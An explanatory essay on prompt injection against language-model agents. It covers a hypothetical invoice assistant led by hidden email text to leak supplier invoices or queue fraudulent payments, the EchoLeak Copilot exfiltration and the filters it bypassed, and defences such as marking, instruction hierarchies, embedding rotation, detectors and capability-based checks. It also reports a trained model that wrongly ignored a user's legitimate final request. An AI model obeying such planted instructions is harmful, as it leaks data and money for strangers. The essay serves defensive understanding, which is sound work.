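# Can prompt injection be eliminated, and what can auditors reasonably require?

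## What prompt injection is and what it can do

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The attacker gets text into the model's input that makes the model do something its operator or user doesn't want. The attacker may type this text directly or place it in an email, a web page or a shared document. If the model only writes prose, a successful attack produces a wrong or embarrassing answer. But companies now connect models to mailboxes, databases and payment systems, so the same attack can make a model send a confidential file to a stranger. A language model connected to tools in this way, so that its output causes actions as well as text, is called an agent.

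### From text to action

A language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, computes which token is likely to come next, adds one, and repeats. An application therefore has to put everything the model needs into a single sequence. The application developer's instructions and descriptions of the available tools usually come first, followed by the user's request and then any material the application has fetched to handle it, such as search results or emails. Special markers separate the parts, and model developers train models to give some parts more weight than others. However, the markers are themselves tokens, and the weighting is a learned tendency that no other software enforces.

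Prompt injection exploits the joining of a developer's instructions to untrusted content, which is any input that someone outside the organisation's control could have written or altered. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, the centre's technical director David C describes developers who join the two and then treat the model's response as if a robust boundary separated them. Inside the model there is no such boundary because, he writes, "there is only ever 'next token'".

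To act, a model writes a tool call, a short structured text that names a function to run and supplies its details, such as a recipient and a message body. The surrounding program runs the function with whatever access rights the developer gave it, appends the result to the sequence, and returns the longer sequence to the model. An agent may repeat this loop many times in one task. If a function returns a stranger's email, the email's text sits in the same sequence as the developer's rules and can influence the next tool call.

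### An invoice assistant

A hypothetical firm uses an agent in its accounts department. The firm is the agent's deployer, whether or not it built the model. Suppliers write to a shared mailbox, and each morning a clerk asks the agent to read the new messages, answer queries and prepare due invoices for payment. The agent has four tools.

| Tool | What it does | What the firm's software permits |
|---|---|---|
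| Read mail | Fetches messages and attachments from the shared mailbox | Messages from any sender |
| Look up invoices | Searches the ledger for invoices, amounts and bank details | Records of all suppliers, read-only |
| Send reply | Sends an email from the firm's address | Any recipient, without review |
| Prepare payment | Enters a payment in the bank's queue | Any account; a clerk releases the queue each afternoon |

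This setup looks reasonable. The ledger search covers all suppliers because the assistant has to answer all of them, and replies go out unreviewed because reviewing them would take up the time the firm hoped to save.

Now suppose someone wants to know what the firm pays one of its suppliers. He sends the mailbox a routine-looking payment query. Further down, perhaps in text too pale for a person to notice, the message has a passage worded as a processing instruction to collect that supplier's open invoices and include them in the answer. The next morning the clerk makes the usual request. The assistant calls the mail tool, and the message enters the token sequence. The model then outputs a ledger search for the supplier's records, and the ledger returns them because the assistant's account has the right to see them. Those records enter the sequence too. The model then calls the reply tool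 with the invoices in the body and the attacker's address as recipient, and the mail server delivers the message. The mailbox, ledger and mail server have all worked as designed, and the clerk sees a finished list of tasks.

A similar passage could get the assistant to enter a transfer to the attacker's account through the payment tool. The transfer would wait in the queue until the afternoon, and the attack would succeed only if the clerk missed one unfamiliar account number in a long batch.

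OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) describes a case much like the leak. A user asks an agent to deal with the night's emails, and one of them leads it to find the user's bank statements and share them with the attacker. OpenAI advises users to avoid very broad requests, such as "take whatever action is needed", because they make it easier for hidden content to mislead the model. The clerk's morning request is that broad, and it has to be for the assistant to be useful.

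### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

The attack on the invoice assistant was an indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker without access to the system puts instructions in content that it reads. In a direct injection, the attacker uses the system personally, as when a customer messages a shop's support chatbot and gets it to print its confidential instructions.

Jailbreaking means persuading a model to break its developer's safety rules, for example by setting up a fictional scene in which they do not apply. The person typing normally wants the forbidden output. In an indirect injection, the user is the victim, and the action may break no safety rule because it is part of the assistant's job, such as emailing invoices. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests therefore gives limited protection against indirect injection, since nothing about the request looks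 dangerous except its source. The terms are used loosely, and Google describes direct injection as a user "jailbreaking" a chatbot.

### Where the term comes from

In September 2022, Riley Goodside posted examples in which GPT-3, an OpenAI model, was asked to translate a sentence and instead output the words that the sentence told it to. A day later, the programmer Simon Willison proposed the name "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022). He took the name from SQL injection, an older attack on databases, because developers were building prompts the way they had once built database queries, by joining strings of text. The first public case came within the week, when strangers got a recruitment startup's Twitter bot to disclose its instructions and post threats. The bot used GPT-3 to answer any mention of remote work.

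Others had found the flaw earlier but had not made it public. According to Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022), the company reported it privately to OpenAI on 3 May 2022 and published the report on 22 September. Preamble's *5 Years of Defending AI* gives the original name as "command injection", the term in its patent application. *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks* (Selvi, 2022), written for the security firm NCC Group, also credits Jon Cefalu with the May report and Goodside with the public release.

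In all these cases the attacker addressed the model directly. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, produced the first study of indirect injection, in which the attacker plants instructions in text that an application is likely to fetch. They tested the method on Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion tools and their own applications built on GPT-4. Instructions on a web page, invisible to the person viewing it, affected the Bing assistant in the browser's sidebar. The threats they described included data theft, fraud and false summaries of documents. They also described a worm that could spread from one mailbox to the next through an email assistant that both reads and sends mail.

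The paper also observed that an attacker may not need to script an agent's steps, because a model given only a goal can work out the searches and messages needed to reach it. The paper demonstrated attacks on systems from early 2023 but reported no success rates, so it established that such attacks were possible but not how often they would work.

### EchoLeak

Two years later, an attack of this kind worked against Microsoft 365 Copilot, one of the most widely used office products. Copilot answers employees' questions using their emails, files and chats. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs, part of Aim Security, reported to Microsoft that a single email could make Copilot leak data. They named the flaw EchoLeak, and it is listed in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities as CVE-2025-32711.

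*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes an attack on Copilot in which the attacker had no account in the target organisation and no way to query Copilot. He had to get one ordinary-looking email, without malware, past the spam filter, and an employee then had to use Copilot in the normal course of work. When a later question caused Copilot to retrieve the email along with internal material, its answer included an image address that carried the internal data. The employee's own software automatically contacted that address to load the image. The researchers call the attack "zero-click" because the employee clicked on nothing. It got past three Microsoft safeguards: a classifier for injection attempts, a filter that removed outside links from answers, and a list of approved domains for loading content.

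Anything in the model's context could leak, according to Aim Labs' *EchoLeak*: the chat history, whatever Copilot had fetched from the organisation's Microsoft 365 data, and preloaded details such as user and company names. Microsoft scored the severity at 9.3 out of 10 and the US National Vulnerability Database at 7.5. Both judged that the attacker needs no privileges and no action by the user. The scores differ because only Microsoft judged that the damage spreads beyond the flawed component and that the attack can also alter some data, according to the component scores in GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a public vulnerability record.

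Microsoft deployed a fix on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install, and the flaw became public on 11 June. Reddy and Gujral mention changes that strip certain links and images from incoming outside content, and reported options to keep outside messages away from Copilot in some contexts. These measures limit how malicious instructions can reach the model and how data can leave, but they do not make the model better at distinguishing a stranger's text from the employee's.

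Nobody has reported a victim. According to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot 'zero-click' vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*, Microsoft said no one had exploited the flaw in the wild, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed exploitation as "none" three days after the disclosure. Much of this relies on Microsoft's own account. Microsoft runs the service and is best placed to know, but an employee would have seen nothing more suspicious during an attack than what looked like a broken image.

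Reddy and Gujral seem to overstate how new EchoLeak was when they call it the first known case of prompt injection weaponised to take data from a production system. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, treats it as an extended variant of data-theft attacks already seen in a dozen products. Aim Labs make a narrower claim that is easier to accept. They say earlier attacks needed the user to point the chatbot at a malicious resource, or could extract only very restricted data, and that EchoLeak had neither limit.

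More such flaws were found in Copilot after the repair. Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), published in June, records another command-injection flaw that could disclose information, again already mitigated and with no known exploitation. The Next Web reported that it exposed emails, calendar entries and indexed files, though the victim had to click once on a link to a genuine Microsoft address. OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026), a machine-written summary on an incident monitor, lists another flaw, also delivered through a crafted link, which Microsoft patched in August.

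### Attacks in the wild

Researchers found all three Copilot flaws. Criminals have been slower to use prompt injection, and in November 2025 OpenAI wrote that it had not yet seen significant adoption of the technique by attackers.

The best public evidence since then is a search of the open web for prompt injections, which Google published in April 2026. Its researchers used Common Crawl, an archive that takes monthly snapshots of two to three billion pages. They searched the pages for well-known injection phrases, had Google's Gemini model classify the intent of each suspicious passage, and then checked the results by hand. They needed the last two steps because most of the initial matches were articles and papers about prompt injection.

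Much of what remained was mild. Some site owners planted pranks, such as an invisible instruction to change the assistant's tone, and others wanted to add context to AI summaries of their pages or get assistants to recommend their business over competitors. Many told AI systems not to crawl their sites, and one tried to lure them to a page that never finishes loading. The malicious injections were a few attempts to steal data and some attempts to delete the files on a user's machine. Google judged both kinds crude and mostly the work of individuals running experiments or pranks, and it saw no significant use of the more advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025. However, malicious detections rose by 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026.

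That figure deserves caution because Google gave the percentage without the counts behind it, and a rise over three months from a small base may not mean much. The method finds attempts, whether or not any assistant acted on them, and it looks for familiar wording, so it is most likely to miss careful attackers. The archive also leaves out most social media and anything behind a login. For the invoice assistant, the largest gap is email, since no public crawl covers a company's mailbox. The data support Google's modest reading that people are experimenting and that interest is growing, but they are little evidence of how often anyone sends such messages to an accounts department.

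### Three questions

Asking whether prompt injection can be "fixed" runs together three questions that may well have different answers.

If a model were immune to prompt injection, no email to the invoice assistant, however it was worded, could lead the model to search the ledger on a stranger's behalf. In *I don't know how to solve prompt injection*, published four days after he proposed the name, Willison (2022) admitted that he had no idea how to beat the attack reliably. David C thought in 2025 that it might never be fully mitigated.

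A deployer can make the whole system safe against a named harm, even if injections still work on the model, provided that the surrounding software blocks the damage. If the mail server sent a supplier's invoices only to that supplier, the leak described above would fail at the last step. The deployer has to name the harm because the guarantee covers nothing else. The same server would still deliver a reply falsely telling a supplier that the firm had cancelled its contract.

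To judge whether the risk is acceptable, a deployer needs an estimate of what could still go wrong and how often, and someone with the authority to decide whether the benefit is worth it. Neither immunity nor a guarantee is required. That person may decide against using the agent, and David C advises that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model. The firm might reasonably let its assistant tell suppliers when to expect their money, but not let it prepare a payment to an account the firm has never paid before.

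## How SQL injection was fixed, and whether the fix carries over

Programs use SQL to query databases. SQL injection, the attack prompt injection is named after, has a fix that works completely wherever developers use it. If prompt injection had such a fix, a deployer could demand it from the supplier and an auditor could check for it in the code.

### A login query and its repair

Suppose the firm with the invoice assistant also runs a website where suppliers log in to see their payments. The supplier types a name and a password, and the site's program asks the database for a matching account. A careless developer builds the query by joining strings of text. For a supplier called tom with the password rose, the program produces this:

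```
SELECT id FROM suppliers WHERE name = 'tom' AND password = 'rose'
```

If the database returns a row, the program lets the visitor in. Now an attacker who doesn't know the password types `tom' OR '1'='1` as the name, a string that appears in OWASP's *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet*, a guide from a software-security non-profit. The program joins the strings as before:

```
SELECT id FROM suppliers WHERE name = 'tom' OR '1'='1' AND password = 'guess'
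```

The developer meant the quotation marks to show where the name begins and ends, but the attacker's own quotation mark ends it early, and the rest of the input becomes part of the command. Databases evaluate AND before OR, so the condition now holds for any account named tom, whatever the password, and the attacker is logged in.

The repair is a parameterised query, in which the developer fixes the structure of the query first and leaves gaps for the values:

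```
SELECT id FROM suppliers WHERE name = ? AND password = ?
```

Given the same input, the database searches for a supplier whose name is literally the whole string, quotation marks included, and finds nobody.

This works because the database determines what the command is before it receives the attacker's string. PostgreSQL, a widely used database, can accept a query as one string of text, which it parses and immediately executes. Its documentation also describes a protocol in which the database first parses the query with the gaps still in it, then binds values to the gaps, and then executes the result. No step after the first parses the attacker's string as SQL. This holds for every possible string, including attacks nobody has thought of yet, so the developer needs no list of dangerous inputs.

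Parameterised queries protect only the values that the developer passes through placeholders. Table names, column names and the sort order can't be passed this way, so OWASP advises choosing them from a fixed list of permitted values. It strongly discourages the older method of neutralising special characters in the input, which it describes as frail and not guaranteed to work in all situations. A parameterised query also doesn't stop a supplier from requesting somebody else's invoice by number if the program can access that invoice and doesn't check who is asking.

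Many developers still don't use parameterised queries to prevent SQL injection. In March 2024, CISA and the FBI urged software makers to eliminate the flaw after attackers had exploited it in a file-transfer product and affected thousands of organisations. CISA's *Eliminating SQL Injection Vulnerabilities in Software* (2024) recommended parameterised queries. SQL injection ranked second in MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025), up from third a year earlier. The ranking draws on 39,080 recorded vulnerabilities, according to MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2025). David C, however, writes that the flaw peaked around 2010 and is now rare in websites. Both may be right, since MITRE ranks reported flaws in all kinds of software and doesn't estimate how many websites have one.

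These failures are at least easy to look for. OWASP tells auditors to search a database's stored procedures for commands that run a query assembled from text. An auditor who finds one knows what is wrong and what fix to request.

### The NCSC's argument

David C wrote his article for the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) because he kept meeting security professionals who expected prompt injection to have a fix like the one for SQL injection. He thinks the comparison is dangerous, and his argument starts with why the SQL fix works. A database engine carries out instructions, while it stores data or uses it in a query, and a parameterised query makes the engine keep the two apart. Engineers fixed other old flaws the same way. For example, modern processors let an operating system mark regions of memory as non-executable, so that data placed there can't run as a program.

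His next premise is that a language model, which only predicts the next token, has no such difference to preserve. He concludes that a fix has no equivalent boundary to enforce. Defences that mark outside text, train the model or detect attacks are all attempts to "overlay a concept of 'instruction' and 'data'" on a technology that lacks one. He says it is "very possible" that a full fix will never come.

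The premise about databases is hard to dispute. The premise about models accurately describes the calculation, but less follows from it than the article suggests. The probabilities of the next token depend on the whole sequence, including the markers between its parts, and training can make the same sentence lead to a tool call after one marker and a summary after another. If a user asks a chatbot to translate a letter that contains the words "call me tomorrow", it will normally translate them. So a system that only predicts tokens can tell instructions from data most of the time. But it has no equivalent of the database's guarantee, which holds for every input because the database finishes parsing before the value arrives. How often a model makes the distinction therefore has to be measured.

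### Measuring separation

Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, gave the first formal definition. They treat a model, *g*, as a function with two inputs, one for instructions and one for data. Take a task *s*, some data *d* and a probe *x*, which is a short request unrelated to the task. Put the probe in the data, then put it in the instructions, and compare what the model does:

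separation(*g*) = average of D( *g*(*s*, *x* + *d*), *g*(*s* + *x*, *d*) )

D measures how much two probability distributions over outputs differ, and the score is the average of D over many triples of task, data and probe. The score would be zero for a model that simply concatenated its two inputs, because it would behave identically in both cases, and high for a model that never executed instructions in the data.

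Nobody can compute this directly, because a model has too many possible outputs. The researchers therefore chose probes with a one-word answer that would hardly ever appear otherwise. In one test, the task is to classify the sentiment of a sentence about a failed product launch, and the data ends with a request to say what a group of crows is called. If the word "murder" appears in the response, the model has executed the probe. To get the practical score, the researchers take the cases in which the word appears when the probe is among the instructions, and compute the share of these in which it doesn't appear when the probe is in the data. A second score, utility, is the share of all cases in which the word appears when the probe is among the instructions. The test set, called SEP, has 9,160 items.

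The table gives both scores, as percentages, for some of the nine models. The researchers first used a plain prompt, then the best of several prompts that told the model which part to execute, and finally fine-tuning (further training).

| Model | Plain prompt: separation / utility | Best prompt: separation / utility | Fine-tuned: separation / utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 20.8 / 83.3 | 95.3 / 96.6 | not tested |
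| GPT-3.5 | 56.6 / 79.2 | 89.5 / 83.2 | not tested |
| Llama-3 (8B) | 30.8 / 86.0 | 49.8 / 74.0 | 98.4 / 51.6 |
| Gemma-2B | 73.2 / 36.7 | 92.4 / 15.3 | 95.0 / 30.1 |
| Average of the seven open models | 37.5 / 67.8 | 52.6 / 62.3 | 95.5 / 50.0 |

The plain-prompt scores slightly understate the models' ability to distinguish instructions from data, because the researchers put the data in the user's message and chat models are trained to do what users ask. GPT-4 made the distinction quite well once the prompt explained it, and its score rose to 95.3 per cent. That is still not a boundary, since a parameterised query that ran one value in twenty as a command would count as broken. The remaining 4.7 per cent comes to roughly 400 executed probes, and these were harmless trivia questions that nobody had designed to defeat a defence.

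GPT-4 had also helped to write the test items, which may have inflated its score. The fine-tuned models separated instructions from data well but became much worse at answering probes they were supposed to answer. Larger or newer models often separated the two less well than their predecessors in the same family, perhaps because they could do both tasks at once. The researchers conjectured that scale alone wouldn't solve the problem. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones. The researchers also point out that experiments like these can't prove that existing techniques will never achieve separation.

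### Marking the outside text

A parameterised query labels a piece of text as a value and guarantees that the database will treat it as one. Defences for language models can be judged on both the labelling and the guarantee.

The simplest defenses label outside text so that the model can tell it apart from the developer's instructions. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways to do this, each with a warning to the model not to obey anything in the marked text. Delimiting puts a symbol before and after the text. Datamarking puts a symbol between the words. Encoding rewrites the whole text in a scheme such as base64, which turns it into an unreadable string of letters and digits that a capable model can still decode.

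Delimiting has the same weakness as the quotation marks in the login query. An attacker who knows the closing symbol can write it into the email and continue with text that seems to come from outside the marked block. The researchers, who worked at Microsoft, advise against delimiting for that reason. For datamarking, they recommend picking a new random marker for each request. With five characters drawn from a set of 30, an attacker has about one chance in 24 million of guessing it. But the rule that gives the marker its meaning is a sentence in the prompt, and whether the model follows that sentence depends on its training. In their tests on GPT models from 2023, marking the text cut the success rate of simple attacks from over half to a few per cent or less.

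It isn't clear that the label is what helps. Hines and colleagues say they don't know why the method works. Google's researchers tried a version on emails, inserting a marker every eight characters, and reported in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) that it worked mainly by breaking up the tokens of the injected text. If so, the model often fails to recognise the instruction, which is useful but isn't the same as recognising it and declining to follow it because of its source.

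Hines and colleagues compare language models to early telephone networks, which carried control tones on the same line as the conversation. Hobbyists learned to imitate the tones to make free long-distance calls. Telephone companies ended this by sending control signals over a separate channel. The researchers wanted a similar separation for language models but saw no straightforward way to build it with current designs.

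### Training a model to rank its sources

Another approach leaves the text unchanged and changes how the model responds to the label. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) compared the language models of the time to a computer on which every program runs with full administrator rights. The OpenAI researchers proposed ranking the developer's system message first, the user's message second, and tool outputs such as web pages last. A model should follow a lower-ranked instruction if it fits the higher-ranked ones, and otherwise ignore it or refuse.

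They taught GPT-3.5 Turbo this ranking by example. For compatible instructions, they took a request such as a 20-line poem in Spanish, split it into pieces, spread the pieces over the ranks and trained the model to write the poem as if the whole request had come from the top. For conflicting instructions, they trained the model to answer as if it had never seen them. To create conflicting instructions in web pages, they trained another model to write injections that confused the first. The trained model resisted attacks much better than one that had only been given the ranking in its prompt, and it also improved on kinds of attack that weren't in its training. But the researchers thought it was "likely still vulnerable" to powerful attacks.

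A computer's processor checks a program's rights before each restricted operation, regardless of how the request is worded. A model trained to put higher-ranked instructions ahead of lower-ranked ones has to interpret both to decide whether they conflict. An attacker can therefore try to word an instruction so that the model misjudges the conflict.

Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-SecAlign*, avoid part of this difficulty by using a simpler rule. They add a separate message type for outside data, in which the model should follow no instructions at all. Ordinary software assembles the messages and ensures that no text can break out of its type. The model then learns to respect the type from pairs of answers. Given data with an injected request, the wanted answer does the user's task and the unwanted answer does the injected one. For each pair, training reduces the quantity

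−log σ( β(Δ<sub>wanted</sub> − Δ<sub>unwanted</sub>) )

where each Δ is the change in the answer's log-probability since training began, β is a constant and σ squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. The quantity gets smaller as the gap between the two answers widens, but it never reaches zero, and no finite gap makes the unwanted answer impossible. On a test built from the SEP data, a defended Llama model with 70 billion parameters carried out 4.0 per cent of injected requests, against 99.7 per cent before.

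An earlier version of the method shows how such training can teach the wrong rule. In training, its designers always put the injected request at the end of the data. When Chen and colleagues tested this version on agents, they found that the model had learned to ignore whatever instruction came last, even if it came from the user. When a user asked it to read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent payment, it returned nothing, because the request was the last thing in its input. After the researchers moved about half of the training injections to the beginning, success on a set of ordinary tool-using tasks rose from 15.5 to 84.5 per cent. The earlier security scores hadn't revealed the mistake, because a model that ignores the final instruction does very well on attacks placed at the end. The earlier version's designers had written in *SecAlign* (2024) that they didn't regard it as a standalone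 solution.

*When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that training gives privileged message types more influence, so an attack becomes stronger if software files a stranger's text under one of them. Chen and colleagues also note that imitation markers inside the data can fool a model even when the software has labelled everything correctly. Research on finer rankings continues with *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), which uses five levels, while earlier published methods stopped at three or four.

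### A label inside the model

The closest thing so far to the telephone companies' separate channel changes how the model represents its input. A language model first turns each token into a long list of numbers called an embedding. Normally a token gets the same embedding whether it comes from the developer or from a stranger, and the model has to infer its role from the surrounding text. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov et al., 2025) gives each token two embeddings. Tokens in the instructions keep the usual one. For tokens in the data, the program takes the numbers in pairs and rotates each pair by 90 degrees. An email program can apply the rotation to every token of every email, and nothing written in the email can undo it.

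The researchers then fine-tuned six models on about 52,000 examples of instructions with data and answers, none of which contained an attack. Separation on SEP was 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points higher than in the same models using special markers and an explanatory prompt. To check that the rotation was responsible, they switched the probes in the data to instruction embeddings and changed nothing else. The model then executed the probes almost twice as often.

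ASIDE supplies the label well. In the Llama model that the researchers examined most closely, a simple classifier could tell instruction tokens from data tokens with perfect accuracy from the first layer on. Yet the models still followed some injected instructions. The average success rate fell from 14.7 to 4.9 per cent on one standard set of attacks, but only from 45 to 36 per cent on another. The later layers didn't always use the label, because the models still learn from examples how to process a rotated token. A database has no corresponding learned step that could fail.

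These were fairly small models, with 7 to 13 billion parameters, and each test was a single request and a single answer. In an agent's loop, the model's earlier outputs become input again, including some based on a stranger's email. Zverev and colleagues left longer exchanges to future work.

### Screening the input

A detector examines outside text before the model sees it and blocks whatever looks like an attack. The simplest kind searches for known phrases. David C warns against relying on these because an attacker can rephrase an instruction in endless ways. More capable detectors are trained models that can recognise unfamiliar wording, but their judgement is learned, like that of the model they protect. Microsoft had such a detector in front of Copilot, and the EchoLeak email got past it.

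A detector reduces the number of attacks that reach the model, but it does not supply a boundary. Any text it lets through enters the token sequence with the same status it would have had without the detector. A detector also has to judge a sentence by its wording, though who wrote it often matters more. Hines and colleagues give the example of a request to transfer fifty dollars to a numbered account, which is harmless if the user types it and an attack if it comes from a document.

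### Requests the assistant should act on

All of this assumes that the developer wants the boundary in the same place as in a database. In the login query, the supplier's name affects which row comes back, but it should never determine which command runs. Chen and colleagues assume that outside content contains nothing for the model to obey. During training, Wallace and colleagues likewise treated every instruction in a web page or tool result as an attack, and they listed this as something to refine.

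The SQL fix doesn't fully carry over to the invoice assistant, because the assistant has to let data affect what it does. When a supplier writes "please send me a copy of invoice 114", the clerk wants the assistant to look up invoice 114 and send it. The email is data, but it rightly determines which tool the assistant calls and with what details. A model that read the request only as information about what the supplier wants, never as a command, would still have to decide whether to grant it. It would face the same decision if asked to send the invoice to a new address, and that request might come from someone pretending to be the supplier. Even a perfectly reliable label would show only that the text came from outside, not whether the model should do what it asks.

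## The confused deputy, and what kind of problem this is

Whether the assistant should send out an invoice depends on who is asking and what that person has a right to see. Long before language models, computer security called a program that gets this wrong a confused deputy. The program has its own authority, and someone without that authority gets the program to use it on their behalf. David C proposes treating prompt injection as an attack on such a deputy, while OpenAI compares it to scams. The two descriptions suggest different fixes and different views of how much failure a deployer can accept.

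### Hardy's compiler

The classic account is *The Confused Deputy* by Norm Hardy (1988), a story he calls "nearly true". It took place at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can execute, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on how people used the programming language and stored them in a file called STAT in its own directory. To allow this, Tymshare gave the compiler a licence to write to any file in that directory.

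The billing records were in the same directory, in a file called BILL. A customer learned the file's name and gave it to the compiler as the place to write the debugging output. The customer had no right to write to BILL, but the compiler did, so the operating system allowed the write and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

Hardy considers the obvious patches and rejects them. The compiler couldn't refuse to write to its own directory, because someone with proper access might want output there. A ban on the name BILL would leave the other sensitive files in the directory exposed. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct until Tymshare granted the licence.

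Hardy argues that the compiler ran with authority from two sources. It was meant to use the customer's authority to write the debugging output and the licence to write the statistics, but it could not specify to the operating system which one it was using. Tymshare added a command to switch between them, but some programs soon needed more than two, and there were other kinds of authority besides access to files.

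He recommends using capabilities, which are references that both identify a resource and carry the right to use it. The customer gives the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a name, and a customer who can't write to BILL has no capability for it to pass on. The compiler keeps one capability of its own, for STAT, and loses its permission for the rest of the directory. UT Austin's lecture slides *The Confused Deputy* explain that on a modern system, the program that launches the compiler can open the debugging file itself and pass on the open file. Unlike a file name, which anyone can type, an open file can come only from a program that already has it.

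### The assistant as a deputy

The leak from the invoice assistant matches Hardy's case quite closely.

| Tymshare | The invoice assistant |
|---|---|
| The compiler | The assistant |
| The customer who names an output file | The stranger who sends an email |
| The name BILL | The passage asking for another supplier's invoices |
| A licence for the whole directory, granted for the sake of STAT | Access to every supplier's records, granted so that the assistant can answer each of them |
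| The billing records | The other supplier's invoices |
| The operating system, which checks the compiler's licence | The ledger, which checks the rights of the assistant's account |

The ledger has no information about whose email led to the search. *CWE-441*, the confused deputy entry in MITRE's catalogue of software weaknesses, defines the flaw as a program passing on a request without preserving where it came from. In MITRE's example, code on a chip can't read some secret data, so it gets a memory controller to copy the data. The fix is for the controller to forward the request under the identity of the code that made it. If a ledger search arrived under the identity of the supplier who wrote the email, the ledger could refuse to return anyone else's invoices.

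However, an email is harder to handle than a file name. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* that the attacker's request reaches an agent as part of a document or message, whereas a traditional deputy gets an explicit call. They add that an agent's decision depends on the prompt and partly on chance, and that its authority comes from several people and systems. Hardy's customer put a file name where the compiler expected one, so the compiler could have demanded a capability there. The supplier's email is prose, so some part of the system has to work out which capability goes with it. The firm's software could do this by using the sender's verified address to open only that supplier's records for the assistant.

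Few agents work like this yet. Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources and found no framework that enforced strict capabilities end to end. They describe combining such capabilities with tasks stated in ordinary language as unexplored. *DelegateGuard* (2026), a newer proposal, ties each capability to a holder and a purpose, so that an agent further down the chain can't reuse it for another job.

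A deployer can't tell from the label alone whether a fix exists. MITRE remarks that most vulnerabilities, including SQL injection, could be called confused deputies, because the vulnerable program already has the access the attacker wants. SQL injection nevertheless has a complete fix. Usage also varies. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) applies the term whenever injected content gets an agent to use legitimate authority for an attacker's goal, which would cover most attacks on agents.

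### Is a language model "inherently confusable"?

David C argues that engineers can mitigate a classical confused deputy but can only reduce the risk from a language model, which is an "inherently confusable deputy." This seems right about the model but too pessimistic about the system around it.

Hardy's compiler read the customer's request correctly but had no way to specify whose authority it was using. A model under prompt injection can instead mistake who is speaking. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that models judge the source of a text by how it sounds more than by its label. In its tests, planted text that imitated a model's own reasoning succeeded 60 per cent of the time against leading models, on tasks where the success rate was otherwise near zero. Attacks were more likely to succeed the more the model's internal state resembled the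 one for the imitated speaker.

But the classical repair works even if the deputy can still be misled. The repaired compiler still wrote to whatever file a customer handed it, but the billing records were safe because it no longer had authority over them. The same approach works with a language model. If the assistant can't open other suppliers' records while it is handling a stranger's email, nothing written in the email can make it leak them.

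Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, examined three toolkits for building agents. All of them let developers choose which tools a model can use, but none checks the details of each call by default. A tool for changing a merchant's payout account would therefore accept any well-formed account number. He added a check between the model and its tools, using a list of permitted accounts that the operator fixes in advance and the model can't change. In a simulated payment assistant, a message styled as business email fraud led each of two models to attempt the unauthorised payout in all ten trials, and the check blocked every attempt.

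This was a small test, run by the check's designer without real money, and a bug in an early version let through a payment whose amount was the special value "not a number". But the models failed every time and the payment never went through, which is evidence against the idea that an unreliable model makes the whole system's risk irreducible. Mellafe Zuvic could also find and fix the bug, while nobody can fix a model's tendency to treat what an email says as true in the same way.

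David C's claim is stronger for an agent that has several authorities at once. Miller, Yee and Shapiro explain in *Capability Myths Demolished* that capabilities make it possible to avoid confusion but don't guarantee it, because the deputy still has to use each one for its intended purpose. The repaired compiler has one capability for STAT and another for the customer's file, and a programmer can read the code to check that it never swaps them. There is no comparable way to check a model that has two suppliers' records open and must choose which to quote. The firm would do better to start a fresh run for each supplier than to trust the model to keep the records separate.

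Even ordinary programs can't rely on capabilities alone. Rajani, Garg and Rezk, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, gave what they believe to be the first formal definition of a program free from such attacks. For every protected location, at least one of these conditions must hold:

- The attacker can't affect what the program finally writes there.
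- The attacker could have written the same thing there directly.

They then proved that capabilities don't always ensure this. Suppose a program copies a number from a file the attacker can edit to one the attacker can't. The program uses the right capability for each file, but the attacker still decides what number ends up in the second file. The same happens if the attacker's input only determines which of two fixed values the program writes.

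The payment tool has this problem. The firm could limit the assistant to accounts it has verified, which would stop a stranger from adding his own. But a supplier's invoice is supposed to determine the amount, so a dishonest supplier can still inflate it. Rajani and colleagues show that tracking the origin of every value prevents all such attacks in their small programming language, but they had to allow exceptions where outsiders should influence protected data. One example is the compiler's billing file, since the charge may properly depend on the size of the customer's program.

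David C's practical advice fits this analysis better than his slogan does. He recommends safeguards outside the model that limit what the system can do, though these can't fully protect decisions that the firm wants outside text to influence.

### The comparison with scams

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (December 2025) concerns the agent in the company's web browser. OpenAI says that prompt injection, like scams and social engineering, is unlikely ever to be fully solved. It wants users to trust an agent as they would trust a competent colleague who knows about security.

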